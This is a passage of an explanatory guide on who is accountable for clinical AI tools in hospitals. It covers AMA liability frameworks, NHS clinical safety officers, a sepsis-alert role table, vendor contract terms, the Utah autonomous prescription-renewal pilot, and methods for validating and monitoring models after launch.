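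The nurse may also lack time. At the flagging rate in the Michigan study of the first Epic model, a hospital with 100 admissions a day would have about 18 flagged patients to check daily, which would take three hours of nursing time at ten minutes each. If the hospital adds no nursing hours, it has made its nurses responsible for these checks without giving them time to do them.

*AI liability*, an opinion piece in Becker's Hospital Review, offers a better division of responsibility. It keeps the clinician as the final decision-maker but limits her duties to using the tool appropriately, checking its output in proportion to the risk, and documenting when she relies on it or overrides it. The health system is responsible for buying the tool, validating it locally, fitting it into the workflow and training staff. The developer is responsible for the design, the data, its performance claims,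 known limitations and telling customers about updates.

Checking an AI tool's output takes time, even when the checking is proportionate to the risk, so a hospital that relies on it should state how many minutes it has allowed for it.

### The American Medical Association's proposals

In autumn 2026 the AMA issued two frameworks and a policy on these questions. The 13 October framework covers AI agents, which carry out a series of steps by themselves instead of only answering questions. Its central principle, as Kallur quotes it in a summary for the National Law Review, is that clinical authority "should be earned through evidence and maintained through demonstrated performance".

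The framework consists of four questions for healthcare providers. The list below applies them to a hypothetical agent that orders repeat blood tests for patients with high sepsis scores.

1. What clinical function does the AI perform? The agent orders one kind of blood test, for adults on general wards only.
2. What shows that it can do this, and what happens if it fails? An unnecessary test costs the patient a needle prick, but a missed one could delay antibiotics.
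3. What may it do, and under what conditions? It may order one test per patient every six hours, it may not order drugs, and a nurse reviews the day's orders.
4. Who is responsible for its risks and outcomes? The AMA's answer depends on each party's authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent or reduce harm.

The last answer is close to the rule above. The AMA also recommends repeatedly reviewing the evidence and the agent's authority, so that a hospital can widen or narrow what the agent may do. No provider has to follow the framework.

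On 29 October the AMA published a second framework, on liability. *Who's responsible when clinical AI goes wrong?* (Muoio, 2026) presents it as building on the association's recent guidance on governance. According to *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026), the framework splits responsibility among physicians, developers and health systems and targets vendors' indemnification clauses. *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026) reports the AMA's argument that physicians shouldn't have to stand between clinical AI and patient harm when much of its development and deployment is outside their control.

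The AMA's House of Delegates, which sets its policy, went further on 9 November. According to NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice*, the association will seek laws shielding physicians from liability for not using an AI tool or for rejecting its advice. Under the same policy, companies that make, sell or distribute a defective clinical AI tool should be liable, instead of the physician, for the harm it does to patients.

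The AMA represents physicians, and these proposals would reduce their liability. The proposals could still be right, because the mock-juror experiments gave doctors some reason to fear disagreeing with a tool, and legal protection could reduce that fear.

But the November policy doesn't fit the October rule very well. Suppose a doctor dismisses a correct sepsis alert without examining the patient, although she had time to. She had the authority and the means to prevent the harm, and could have learned what she needed at the bedside. Under the October rule she is accountable, but a broad immunity would protect her from any claim. The effect would depend largely on how legislators worded the laws. Protecting only reasonable refusals would change little, because negligence law already does that in principle, but protecting every refusal would remove one reason to take alerts seriously.

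The part about defective products has a similar problem. If a faulty tool fails to mark an obvious tumour and the radiologist barely looks at the X-ray, both have contributed to the miss, but the policy, taken literally, would place all the liability on the vendor.

The AMA has also published a framework with the Digital Medicine Society under which physicians are still ultimately responsible for decisions that reflect a patient's goals, according to TechTarget's *AMA, DiMe launch AI framework for physicians amid rapid tech progress*. The two positions are compatible if the physician answers for the decision and the vendor for the tool, but a hospital still has to decide where the physician's responsibility ends and the vendor's begins. The AMA and the medical boards are discussing the issue and published the proceedings of a joint forum on 12 November, as *AMA and FSMB Release Proceedings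 on Accountability and Responsibility for AI* (2026) reports.

### Joint Commission guidance and the NHS safety officer

The Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, issued guidance in September 2025 with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a group of health systems, technology companies and others. *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare* covers seven areas: governance, privacy and transparency, data security, quality monitoring, confidential reporting of safety events, assessment of risk and bias, and training. The guidance is voluntary and largely leaves each organisation to decide who does what, so a hospital could set up a committee for all seven areas without making anyone responsible for reading the vendor's update notices.

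The NHS in England has two mandatory standards for health software, DCB0129 for manufacturers and DCB0160 for the organisations that use it. Each requires a clinical safety officer, a registered clinician trained in risk management who oversees the work on hazards and approves the written case that the system is safe enough to use. For a sepsis alert, the manufacturer's officer might record the hazard that a blood pressure reading entered late lowers the score. The hospital's officer would add local hazards, such as a ward where nurses enter readings only at the end of a round.

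| | Who it covers | Binding? | Who answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMA frameworks | Physicians, developers and health systems | No | Whoever has the authority, control, knowledge and ability to prevent harm |
| Joint Commission and CHAI | Healthcare organisations | No | The organisation, which assigns the work |
| NHS standards | Manufacturers and NHS organisations | Yes | Each organisation, with a clinical safety officer who approves the safety case |

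The vendor and the hospital each have an officer whom the other can call about an update. But the standards cover health software in general, and an officer responsible for dozens of systems may have little time for any one model. She may also approve a safety case that depends on nurses answering alerts, even though she can't control how many nurses are on duty. A US hospital could copy the role without waiting for a rule, as long as it gives the officer enough time and the power to delay a launch.

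Brian Anderson, CHAI's chief executive, says that in most US states the healthcare provider is liable when something goes wrong with an AI tool (Tanner, 2026, *The liability battle over medical AI is coming*). Hospitals can object that they didn't build the model and often can't inspect it. Vendors can answer that they don't set the threshold, staff the ward or see the patient. Both are right about different tasks, so it is more useful to assign responsibility for each task than for "the AI" as a whole.

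### A role table for a sepsis alert

Suppose a 400-bed hospital buys a sepsis alert tool and sends its alerts to rapid response nurses, who call the ward doctor. Each task in the table has one accountable owner. Other people may do the work, but the owner has to explain what happened if it goes wrong or isn't done.

| Task | Accountable owner | Who does the work | Who must be told |
|---|---|---|---|
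| Selection | Chief medical officer | Doctors, nurses, IT and purchasing staff | Ward managers |
| Local validation | Head of clinical analytics | Analysts, and clinicians who review charts | Chief medical officer, vendor |
| Threshold | Physician in charge of sepsis care | Analysts, who estimate alerts per shift | Nursing director, before any change |
| Response | Nursing director | Rapid response nurses and ward doctors | Physician in charge of sepsis care |
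| Override | Treating physician | The same physician, after someone examines the patient | Nurse who relayed the alert |
| Updates | Clinical safety officer | Vendor gives notice, analysts retest, IT staff install | Physician in charge of sepsis care, nursing director |
| Monitoring | Head of clinical analytics | Analysts | Clinical safety officer, nursing director, vendor |
| Incident report | Clinical safety officer | Whoever notices the problem, then an investigator | Patient, vendor, and regulators where the law requires it |
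| Shutdown | Medical director on duty | IT staff on call | All wards, vendor |

The hospital should put a name and a deputy beside each title so that staff know whom to call. It can then check each row against the rule by asking the owner what they would do today if the task became urgent. For example, a medical director on duty who doesn't know how to reach the IT staff at three in the morning can't be responsible for the shutdown.

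Different people are responsible for the threshold and the response. If the physician in charge of sepsis care lowers the threshold, he may double the work of nurses who report to someone else. He should at least tell the nursing director beforehand, and a hospital with few spare nurses should probably require her agreement.

The treating physician is responsible for each override, but not for the overall pattern. If staff dismiss nine in ten alerts at night, the cause is probably the alert threshold or the staffing, and reprimanding individual doctors won't fix either. The monitoring owner has to notice the pattern and report it to the people who can change the threshold or the staffing.

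The same person is responsible for both local validation and monitoring, so she may be slow to report that a tool she approved has stopped working. A large hospital could assign the two jobs to different people. A small hospital may have only one person who can do either job, but it could ask another hospital to review her results once a year.

Most US hospitals make several entities accountable for evaluating their predictive AI. A hospital that does this can keep them all involved in the evaluation and still make one person accountable for it.

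### How one unowned task harms patients

Suppose the hospital has filled in every row except the one for updates. In March the vendor emails to say that a new version will give most patients lower scores. The email goes to the project manager who ran the launch, but he left in January. The IT staff install the new version on schedule, and nobody adjusts the threshold.

The old version caught 60% of sepsis cases at that threshold, but the new one catches 40%. In a hospital with 50 sepsis cases a month, that means 20 correct alerts instead of 30. Nurses also get fewer false alerts, so nobody complains. By the time the analysts notice the drop in their June quarterly report, 30 patients have gone without an alert that the old version would have sent.

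Doctors will have recognised sepsis in most of those patients anyway. In the Michigan study, an alert might have sped up treatment for about five of every 22 patients the model caught. At that rate, about seven of the 30 would have got antibiotics late.

No one seems to have neglected an assigned duty. The vendor sent its notice, the IT staff followed their schedule, and the nurses answered every alert they received. A policy that "the clinician decides" would not have helped, because the clinicians had no alert to decide about.

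If the clinical safety officer had been responsible for updates, the notice would have gone to her. She could have delayed the installation while the analysts ran the new version on the previous three months of records. They would have seen the lower scores, and the physician in charge of sepsis care could have lowered the threshold to match.

### Contract terms that move responsibility

The role table binds only the hospital's own staff, so the hospital has to put the vendor's duties in the contract. The contract may also shift the cost of a failure between the hospital and the vendor.

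An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's losses from certain claims. Suppose a court awards a patient $1 million and holds the hospital 60% responsible and the vendor 40%. Without an indemnity, the vendor pays $400,000. If the hospital has promised to indemnify the vendor against all claims from clinical use, the hospital may have to pay the full $1 million, even though part of the fault lay in the model. Under an indemnity that follows the allocation rule, the vendor would cover claims caused by defects, undisclosed limitations and unannounced updates, and the hospital would cover claims caused by using the tool outside its instructions.

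A contract can also cap what the vendor pays. If the cap is one year's fees and the hospital pays $150,000 a year, the hospital could have to pay the remaining $250,000 of the vendor's $400,000 share.

A vendor may use a disclaimer to limit what it promises, for example by stating that the output is for information only or that a clinician must verify every result. Patients haven't signed the contract, so the disclaimer doesn't normally bind them, but it can weaken the hospital's claim against the vendor. Buyers should compare the disclaimer with the sales material. If a vendor advertises the hours its AI scribe saves but requires clinicians to check every line of its notes, the hospital may be able to save that time only by breaking the contract.

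A performance warranty is a promise that the tool will reach a stated standard. A useful one specifies the measure, the patients, the definition of the condition and what happens if the tool falls short. A promise of "at least 80% sensitivity" means little if the vendor counts sepsis by billing codes and the hospital counts it by blood results. A breach is also harder to prove with few cases. With 50 sepsis cases, the margin of error for sensitivity is about 11 percentage points either way, so a result of 70% might not be enough. With 400 cases, the margin is about four points. If the tool does fall short, the remedy could be a refund, a repair within a fixed time or the right to leave the contract.

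Hospitals also need notice of updates, because regulators may not review each one. Under the FDA's August 2025 guidance, a vendor can submit a plan for certain changes to an AI device for advance review, then make those changes without a new application. A contract could require the vendor to provide 30 days' notice, a description of what changed, and a test copy, and could let the hospital delay installation unless the update fixes an urgent safety problem.

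The AMA wants changes to trigger audits as well. TechTarget's *AMA takes aim at AI prior auth* reports that, under a policy from the AMA's 2026 annual meeting, the triggers could include significant changes to the model, its training data or clinical guidelines. A change in guidelines is easy to overlook because it can make the tool's advice wrong without any change to the software. The vendor may not know that the hospital has changed its preferred antibiotic, for example, so the hospital has to watch for such changes itself.

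*AI liability* points out that neither an internal review nor a court can establish the cause of a failure without knowing which version of the tool ran, what it produced and what uncertainty it displayed. Investigators need logs for this, and when the tool runs on the vendor's servers, the vendor may hold the only copy. The contract should therefore specify what the vendor records, how long it keeps the records, how quickly it must hand them over, and what happens to them when the contract ends.

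A vendor's indemnity protects a hospital only to the extent that the vendor can pay, and insurers are withdrawing some of the cover that vendors rely on to do so. National Law Review's *Insurance When AI Agents Are the Decision-Makers* reports that in January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard US policy forms, published exclusions for injuries arising from generative AI. Many leading insurers have filed to adopt them. The insurer Berkley has introduced an exclusion for any actual or alleged use of AI by anyone. This exclusion might not hold up, because courts interpret ambiguous wording against the insurer, but a hospital shouldn't depend on that. It should read the vendor's insurance policy as well as its own before signing a contract.

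Many hospitals can't negotiate all these terms. A hospital that gets its sepsis model from the supplier of its record system can hardly threaten to switch suppliers over one clause, and may do better by bargaining together with other customers. If it can get only two of the terms, notice of updates and access to logs are probably the most valuable, because they help prevent harm, while an indemnity only covers the cost afterwards. A hospital that can't get either should use the tool for less risky tasks or not buy it, since it would be responsible for a model it can't monitor.

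### When a tool acts without review of each case

The sepsis table is designed for workflows in which a person acts between the alert and the treatment, but some tools no longer work that way. National Law Review's *American Medical Association's New AI Billing Codes Draw Nursing Opposition* explains that the AMA's billing codes class AI services as assistive, augmentative or autonomous, depending on how much of the clinical work the algorithm does.

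With an autonomous tool, no clinician sees the case in time to override it. The duty of care for each case has to pass to the people who set limits on what the tool may do, check a sample of its actions and can stop it. The hospital or company needs an owner for each of these tasks, and another for the cases the tool rejects.

Utah is testing such an arrangement. In January 2026 the state announced a pilot in which software from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions for common long-term medicines. Under the announced terms, doctors would review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug before the software renewed prescriptions in that class on its own.

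That review can show that the software isn't often wrong, but not that serious errors are rare. If doctors find no errors in 250 renewals, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1.2%, or 120 wrong renewals in every 10,000. Somebody has to keep checking a sample after the software starts working alone, looking hardest for patients whose kidney function or other medicines have changed since their last prescription.

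Under the allocation rule, Doctronic is mainly responsible because it controls the questions, the grounds for refusing a renewal and the point at which a human takes over. The doctor who first prescribed the drug may not know about the renewal, and the pharmacist sees the prescription but not the answers that led to it. The pharmacist should still be responsible for problems that pharmacists ordinarily catch, such as a dangerous combination of drugs. The state can withdraw its permission, so it should be responsible for reading the results and acting on them.

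Doctronic has obtained malpractice insurance, which Anderson thinks might be a sign that more technology companies will accept some liability for semi-autonomous tools. He told a Newsweek conference that Utah was considering shared liability. The policy suggests that an insurer was willing to price the risk, but a patient would need to know what it excludes and how much it pays before taking much comfort from it.

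Hospitals' insurance is less certain to cover autonomous tools. *Insurance When AI Agents Are the Decision-Makers* gives the example of an AI scribe that invents a critical statement in a visit note. If the physician reads the note and misses the error, the patient has an ordinary malpractice claim, which the hospital's professional liability insurance should cover. If the false statement is automatically entered into a prescription order, with no human error in between, it is unclear whether the policy covers the claim. A hospital should ask its insurer about coverage before it removes human review.

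Some physicians want to stop AI systems from gaining the legal standing of doctors. A resolution that the AMA received in March 2026, which cites Doctronic in its references, would have the association draft model legislation to keep the FSMB from enabling independent licences for AI "providers". A regulator can revoke a licence, but it can also revoke permission for a limited pilot and attach conditions to that permission. Refusing licences doesn't settle who is responsible for a tool that already operates without one.

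Payment may encourage hospitals to use AI tools autonomously before anyone has settled who is responsible for them. The AMA's coding panel has proposed a category of billing codes for algorithms that interpret scans, laboratory results or heart rhythms without a physician doing the analysis. Nursing organisations object that hospitals would earn money from the software while bedside nurses still couldn't bill for their own work. A billing code doesn't establish that a tool is safe or who is accountable for it, but a hospital that charges for an analysis no physician performed will have trouble arguing that a physician was responsible for it.

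A *JAMA* viewpoint described by TechTarget argues that, in the cognitive parts of medicine, AI alone is likely to provide better care than physicians do, whether or not they use AI. Its authors include the chief executive of an AI health company and a venture capitalist, who could profit if hospitals agree. If they are right about even some tasks, requiring a clinician to review every case could make care worse, and hospitals would need to put more responsibility on the people who choose, limit and monitor the tool.

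Health systems and the leading AI laboratories haven't agreed on who will be responsible for more general agents and who will control them, which Anderson describes as "a standoff". He says hospitals are deeply concerned about high-risk uses, particularly that an agent could act outside their protected systems and expose patients' private information.

Each party has to be responsible for what it controls. A hospital decides which records an agent can open and which orders it can place, so the hospital should be responsible if it gives the agent too much access. The laboratory can change the model and may see the same failure at many customers, so it should be responsible for warning them and fixing the problem. If another company builds the medical product on the laboratory's model, the contracts have to cover that company too, so that it passes warnings on to the hospital. Both the hospital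 and the laboratory should be able to stop the agent without waiting for the other.

An AI laboratory that wants to change the model without notice, while the hospital answers for every result, is asking the hospital to take the blame for the laboratory's decisions. Until the two agree on better terms, the hospital can restrict AI agents to steps that staff can check or undo, such as preparing an order that a doctor must release.

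## Testing before launch and monitoring afterwards

Contracts and role tables only help if somebody notices that a tool isn't working. A hospital therefore has to test the tool before clinicians depend on it and keep measuring its performance afterwards. The table applies the usual sequence of testing and monitoring to a sepsis alert in the 400-bed hospital described earlier.

| Stage | What the hospital measures | Who decides to continue | What stops or delays it |
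|---|---|---|---|
| Local validation | Sensitivity, positive predictive value and alerts per day on past cases | Chief medical officer | Sensitivity is below the agreed minimum, or nurses couldn't check all the alerts |
| Silent trial | The same on live data, plus missing inputs and late scores | Clinical safety officer | Live results are much worse than past ones |
| Limited launch | Responses, time to antibiotics and harm, compared with wards that have no alerts | Chief medical officer and nursing director | An alert leads to serious harm, or treatment is no faster |
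| Wider use | The same on each new ward | Nursing director | The ward has nobody free to respond |
| Scheduled review | Changes since launch | Clinical safety officer | Accuracy or response falls below the minimum |
| Retirement | Whether staff still need the tool | Chief medical officer | Staff have no working replacement |

### Local validation on past cases

In local validation, analysts run the tool on the hospital's old records and compare its output with what clinicians later established. If the hospital has 50 sepsis cases a month, eight months of records contain 400, enough to estimate a sensitivity of 60% to within about five percentage points. If a tenth of those patients are on dialysis, the margin for them is about 15 points. The hospital would need several more years of records to estimate the tool's sensitivity for dialysis patients to within five points.

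Testing on old records can make a tool look better than it is, because the records may include information that nobody had at the point when the tool would have run. *Advancing healthcare AI governance through a comprehensive maturity model* (Hussein, Zink and colleagues, 2026) describes a public set of chest images in which 80% of patients with a collapsed lung were already being treated with a chest tube. A model trained on those images could learn to recognise the tube instead of the collapsed lung. It would then do well on similar X-rays but miss collapsed lungs in patients who have not yet been treated. A hospital can check for this by testing the tool separately on X-rays taken before treatment.

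### The silent trial

In a silent trial, the tool runs on live data but the clinicians treating the patients can't see its output. Data scientists at Stanford Health Care use this stage to check that the tool processes its inputs correctly, that inputs and outputs resemble those in old records, and that both stay stable during the trial (Callahan, McElfresh and colleagues, 2024, *Standing on FURM ground*). For example, a blood result that is always present in old records may reach the live system an hour too late.

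The trial also shows how many alerts nurses would get on each shift, and how many of the flagged patients were already on antibiotics. Two months would include about 100 sepsis cases, which gives a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. That is enough to catch a tool that fails badly on live data, but not one that is slightly worse than expected.

The hospital should decide beforehand whom to call if someone looking at the hidden output sees a patient who seems to be in danger. It could also let analysts see the results only after several days, which is defensible while the tool is unproven, because patients still get ordinary care.

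### A limited launch with a comparison group

Next, some staff start receiving the output and acting on it. Callahan and colleagues call this a "loud" deployment and note that hospitals can randomize it. A hospital with ten wards could choose five at random to get alerts in March, give the other five alerts in June, and compare the two groups in the months between. As in Kaiser Permanente's staggered rollout, a change that affected both groups at once would be less likely to distort the result.

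A single hospital can't use a launch like this to find out whether the alerts save lives. At 50 sepsis cases a month, it would take nearly 14 years to reach the 8,200 patients needed for the two-group trial described earlier. The hospital can instead measure the steps the alerts are supposed to change, such as how soon a nurse examines the patient and how soon antibiotics start. It should also count antibiotics given to patients who turned out to have no infection.

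If treatment is no faster after three months, the hospital has little reason to extend the alerts to other wards, however accurate they are. It might first try sending the alerts to someone else or changing the response to them.

### Deciding in advance what counts as failure

Before each stage, the hospital should write down the minimum results it will accept, because people who have spent a year on a project can usually find a reason to continue it. *An Acceptance Criteria Framework for Determining the Implementation Fit* criticizes Stanford's process on this point. It accepts that Stanford's decisions are well informed, but objects that they include no specific test of model performance.

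*AEGIS* is a system for overseeing medical AI models that change after they reach the market. It compares each new version of a model with preset thresholds, then recommends approval, conditional approval, clinical review or rejection.

Fixed thresholds can trigger false alarms because monthly results vary by chance. Suppose the hospital investigates whenever the sepsis tool's sensitivity in a month is below 50%. With 50 sepsis cases a month and a true sensitivity of 60%, this would happen about once every year and a half even if nothing had changed. If an update had cut the true sensitivity to 40%, as in the earlier example of the unread email, the rule would trigger an investigation in the first month about nine times in ten. Detecting such a drop early seems worth a few unnecessary investigations, but the threshold should not trigger an automatic shutdown.

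### Duke's oversight process

Duke Health reviews algorithms used in patient care through its Algorithm-Based Clinical Decision Support (ABCDS) Oversight programme. Bedoya, Economou-Zavlanos and colleagues (2022) introduced the programme in *A framework for the oversight and local deployment* because many health systems were using models without clearly understanding their effects or having a plan to monitor them. Teams must register their algorithms, partly to establish who owns each one, according to Duke AI Health's *New Requirements For Algorithms that Involve Patient Care at Duke*.

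According to Duke AI Health's *The ABCDS Oversight Committee*, the vice dean for data science and the chief quality officer for health technology lead the committee. Its other members include nursing and innovation leaders and the chairs of three subcommittees, on regulation, evaluation, and implementation and monitoring.

*Strategies for mitigating artificial intelligence bias in healthcare* divides the process into four phases with checkpoints. Developers first test the model on past data, then run it silently on live data. The model then has a limited launch to measure its effectiveness before it goes into general use.

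Duke Health's *ABCDS Oversight Fast Track Evaluation of Real World Readiness* (2024) lists the evidence a team may have to provide, including a training plan, screenshots of the interface and a fact sheet that users can open. The team also has to document changes that could affect how regulators treat the tool, such as a new threshold or a new action that staff take in response to its output. This matters because a hospital can make a tool riskier without changing the software, for instance by letting nurses start treatment based on an alert that used to prompt only an examination.

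Hussein and colleagues report that Duke's process covered 52 models when Bedoya and colleagues described it. One committee can therefore oversee many tools, but the count doesn't show how many tools the committee stopped or whether patients did better as a result.

*Governance of Clinical AI applications to facilitate safe and equitable deployment* reports another large health system's decisions, with ten deployments, two retirements and one decision not to deploy across nine applications. It uses "retirement" only for tools that the health system no longer needs, and treats removal because of errors separately. The distinction is useful because a hospital that removes a tool for errors should also look for patients the errors harmed.

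### Stanford's six assessments

Stanford Health Care requires every AI system proposed for deployment there to undergo an assessment called FURM, for "fair, useful and reliable models". In the first stage, assessors identify the problem the tool would solve, simulate how much it could help given the staff available, project its costs, and use interviews to look for ethical problems. The second stage covers installing the tool and naming the people responsible, and the third covers planning the silent trial, the launch and the monitoring.

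An executive committee reads the first-stage reports every month and recommends which projects should continue. Callahan and colleagues describe its first six cases.

| Proposed use | Patients a year | Expected to pay for itself? | Advanced to implementation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improving inpatient documentation and billing codes | About 35,000 | Yes | Yes |
| Measuring calcium in heart arteries on CT scans | About 5,800 | Yes | No |
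| Identifying sepsis acquired in hospital | About 2,700 | No | No |
| Finding peripheral arterial disease (narrowed arteries, usually in the legs) | About 1,400 | Yes | Yes |
| Preventing emergency visits by cancer patients | About 700 | No | No |
| Finding a severe type of heart attack in the emergency department | About 150 | No | No |

Stanford's reasons for holding projects back went beyond the accuracy of the models. The cancer project needed full-time nurses to contact a fairly small number of patients. The heart attack tool would have affected so few people that the cost per patient was high. For sepsis, the projected cost of missed cases was too large compared with the benefit of the cases the tool would catch. Stanford could reach these conclusions before paying for installation, which Callahan and colleagues put at over $200,000 for a single model.

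Callahan and colleagues say a tool doesn't have to pay for itself, but none of the three that needed outside money had advanced. They also consider the number of patients who benefit when judging whether something is a "worthy project". This could count against tools for rare emergencies, where 150 patients a year might gain more than thousands of patients at low risk.

The ethical review raised concerns even about the two projects that advanced. The documentation tool could increase patients' bills. The arterial disease project aimed to reduce missed cases among women and people who aren't white, but the patients it would reach were mostly white.

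Only one of the six had completed all three stages, so the paper has much more information about how Stanford chooses tools than about how they perform after launch. Callahan and colleagues had enough staff to complete one stage of one assessment a month.

### How many US hospitals test their models

The most cited figures come from a study by Paige Nong and colleagues in *Health Affairs*. Of US hospitals that used predictive models, 61% had evaluated them for accuracy on data from their own health system, and 44% had evaluated them for bias, according to the Healthcare Innovation article *Researchers*. Hospitals with more money and technical expertise were more likely to do these evaluations, according to Nong's university, the University of Minnesota.

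ASTP has newer figures, from a 2024 survey. The table covers hospitals that use predictive AI.

| | All or most models, 2023 | All or most models, 2024 | Any models, 2024 | Don't know, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tested for accuracy | 63% | 71% | 82% | 15% |
| Tested for bias | 44% | 57% | 74% | 21% |
| Evaluated or monitored after launch | Not asked | 58% | 79% | 18% |

Nong's figures almost match ASTP's 2023 figures for hospitals that tested all or most of their models, so they probably measure the same thing. On that basis, accuracy testing rose by about eight percentage points and bias testing by 13. Comparing Nong's 61% with the newer 82% would wrongly suggest that testing rose by a third.

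Nearly all the hospitals that didn't report testing said they didn't know whether they did any, even though the survey went to the person who knew most about the hospital's health IT, usually the chief information officer. If that person doesn't know whether anyone monitors the models, the hospital probably has no working process for acting on monitoring results.

The survey also doesn't show how good the testing is. A hospital could answer yes after reviewing a vendor's report once. *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (2026), a policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (HAI), describes most radiology AI in use as lacking robust performance monitoring. The survey and the brief can both be right if many hospitals do some monitoring but few do it well.

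Hospitals can't assume that vendors will monitor their tools after launch. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review in which only 9% of FDA-registered AI healthcare tools had a plan for surveillance after launch.

### What to monitor

*Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care* (Keyes, Callahan and colleagues, 2025) describes Stanford's approach to monitoring. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Stanford Health Care Focuses on Fair, Useful, and Reliable AI Models* (2026), Stanford checks whether the system is running properly, whether the model still performs well, and how it affects operations. A hospital needs all of these checks, since an accurate model is no use if its alerts stop reaching the ward.

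| Measure | Where the data come from | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Reference answers for a random sample, including patients the tool didn't flag | Treatment prompted by alerts changes outcomes |
| *o* and *u* | Cases where the clinician answered before seeing the output | Few cases are informative |
| Override rate | Software logs | It can fall for good or bad reasons |
| Time to action | Times of the alert, examination and treatment | Fast treatment may be unnecessary treatment |
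| Results by patient group | The same data, split by group | Small groups give uncertain results |
| Drift | Inputs, scores and accuracy compared with those at launch | Inputs can change without affecting accuracy |

If a workflow shows the tool's output first, a hospital could measure over-reliance (*o*) and under-reliance (*u*) by hiding the output in a random 5% of cases until the clinician has recorded an answer. For yes-or-no questions, reviewers need a reference answer only where the clinician's first answer and the tool's differ. In the earlier example, that means 200 reviews instead of 1,000. Reviewers should still check some of the cases where the two agree, because both may have missed a finding.

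Averages can hide a failure in one group of patients. If a sepsis tool has a sensitivity of 62% for the nine-tenths of patients who speak English and 42% for the rest, its overall sensitivity is still 60%. Cary and colleagues recommend separating results by race and ethnicity, language, sex, age, insurance and social circumstances. A hospital will seldom have enough cases to do this every month, but it can combine a year's cases.

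Drift is a change in a tool's performance after launch because patients, equipment, practice or the software changed. Dolin and colleagues argue that hospitals should use one statistical test for changes in the data and another for loss of performance. A computer can detect within a day that a laboratory has started reporting results in different units, but testing for loss of performance requires reference answers, which may take weeks to obtain. A hospital needs both tests because a change in the data may be harmless, and performance can fall even when the data look the same.

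Before the reference answers arrive, software can flag uncertain results from some tools. Stanford HAI describes a set of additional models that signals when confidence in a brain-bleed detector's result is low. A hospital could send those scans for closer review, though the additional models may make some of the same mistakes as the detector.

Cary and colleagues suggest reviews 30 and 90 days after launch and every quarter after that. Quarterly reviews suit slow changes, but detecting a broken data feed requires automatic daily checks. Some events should also prompt an immediate review, and *Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers* lists new software versions, altered data feeds, new devices, changes in the patient population and redesigned workflows.

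### A falling override rate

Suppose a tool gives clinicians 1,000 yes-or-no recommendations a month, and they override 22% in January but only 16% in June. The table gives two possible explanations.

| Recommendations | January | June, if the tool improved | June, if clinicians check less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right and followed | 720 | 810 | 740 |
| Right but overridden | 80 | 90 | 60 |
| Wrong and overridden | 140 | 70 | 100 |
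| Wrong but followed | 60 | 30 | 100 |
| **Override rate** | **22%** | **16%** | **16%** |

If the tool improved, clinicians check as they did before and have fewer errors to catch, so the number of wrong recommendations they follow halves, from 60 to 30. If clinicians are checking less, the tool is as accurate as it was in January, but they now follow 100 wrong recommendations.

A manager who sees only the override rate can't tell whether the tool has improved or clinicians are catching fewer of its errors, and may praise the staff in either case. Reviewing 200 randomly chosen recommendations would probably show which has happened. Reviewers would find about 20 wrong recommendations if the tool had improved and about 40 if it hadn't. In the second case, they would also find that clinicians now override only 50% of the wrong ones, down from 70%.

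### How alerts distort later accuracy figures

A tool that helps patients can seem to become less accurate. Suppose a hospital uses one to predict which ward patients will need intensive care. In the silent trial, the tool flags 100 patients, of whom 40 later need intensive care. It misses 10 others who do, so its positive predictive value is 40% and its sensitivity is 80%.

After launch, doctors treat flagged patients sooner and keep 15 of those 40 out of intensive care. The tool still flags the same kinds of patients, but now only 25 of the 100 need intensive care, so its positive predictive value falls to 25%. Its sensitivity falls to 71%, because it flags 25 of the 35 patients who still need intensive care. An analyst who didn't know that doctors were treating flagged patients sooner would conclude that the model had drifted.

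Retraining the model on these records could harm patients. The model would learn that patients like the 15 are at low risk, although they did well only because doctors treated them. It might then stop flagging such patients, which would delay their treatment.

The distortion can also occur in the opposite direction. In the study of the second Epic model, for example, an alert could prompt the same orders that the study used to define sepsis.

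No method removes the problem completely, but a hospital can reduce it in several ways:

- Keep the silent trial's results as a baseline, since no alerts affected them.
- Have reviewers judge whether the patient was ill when the alert appeared, using only information from before the alert.
- Compare outcomes with those on wards that don't have the tool yet.
- Hide alerts at random for a few patients whose scores are only just above the threshold.

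The last option gives the clearest answer, but it becomes hard to justify once there is good evidence that the alerts help. It needs ethical approval, and staff must continue ordinary monitoring of the patients whose alerts they can't see.

### Responding to a suspected failure

A hospital should plan its response to problems before they occur. *Clinical Domain* recommends choosing in advance which results will lead the hospital to recalibrate, suspend or retire the tool, or to call the vendor. The Digital Medicine Society suggests pausing the tool first, then recalibrating it, and retiring it if recalibration fails.

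If the night nurse in the earlier example reports that every patient on her ward has the same sepsis score, the hospital could respond as follows:

1. Protect patients. The medical director on duty suspends the tool, and nurses switch to the vital-signs score they have rehearsed. Doctors reassess patients whom staff may have considered safe because of a low score.
2. Preserve the evidence. IT staff save the model version, the settings, the inputs and the scores before anyone restarts or updates the software. The hospital should have its own record of the version and not depend on the vendor's.
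3. Tell the vendor, and the regulator where the law requires it. The vendor may need to warn other hospitals. If the tool is a medical device, US hospitals must report a death it may have contributed to within ten working days, to both the FDA and the manufacturer.
4. Find the cause. Analysts rerun the saved inputs, which can show whether the fault was in the model, the data feed or the display. Someone should also ask staff why nobody reported it earlier.
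5. Tell affected patients what happened, whether it harmed them, and what the hospital will do about it.
6. Decide whether to restart. The repaired tool should run silently first, and somebody other than the project's leader should approve its return.

The fifth step may require a search for patients affected by the fault. Suppose the fault began three weeks earlier and the hospital has admitted 525 patients since. Running a working copy of the model on the saved data might flag 95 of them. Doctors would review those patients' charts and might find that 12 had sepsis and that three of the 12 got antibiotics late. They should also review a sample of the other 430, since a working model misses cases too.

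The hospital owes those three patients or their families an explanation. It is harder to decide what to tell the nine who had sepsis but got antibiotics on time. Telling them might cause worry without changing their care, but if the hospital tells only the people it believes it harmed, everyone else has to trust its judgment about who was harmed.

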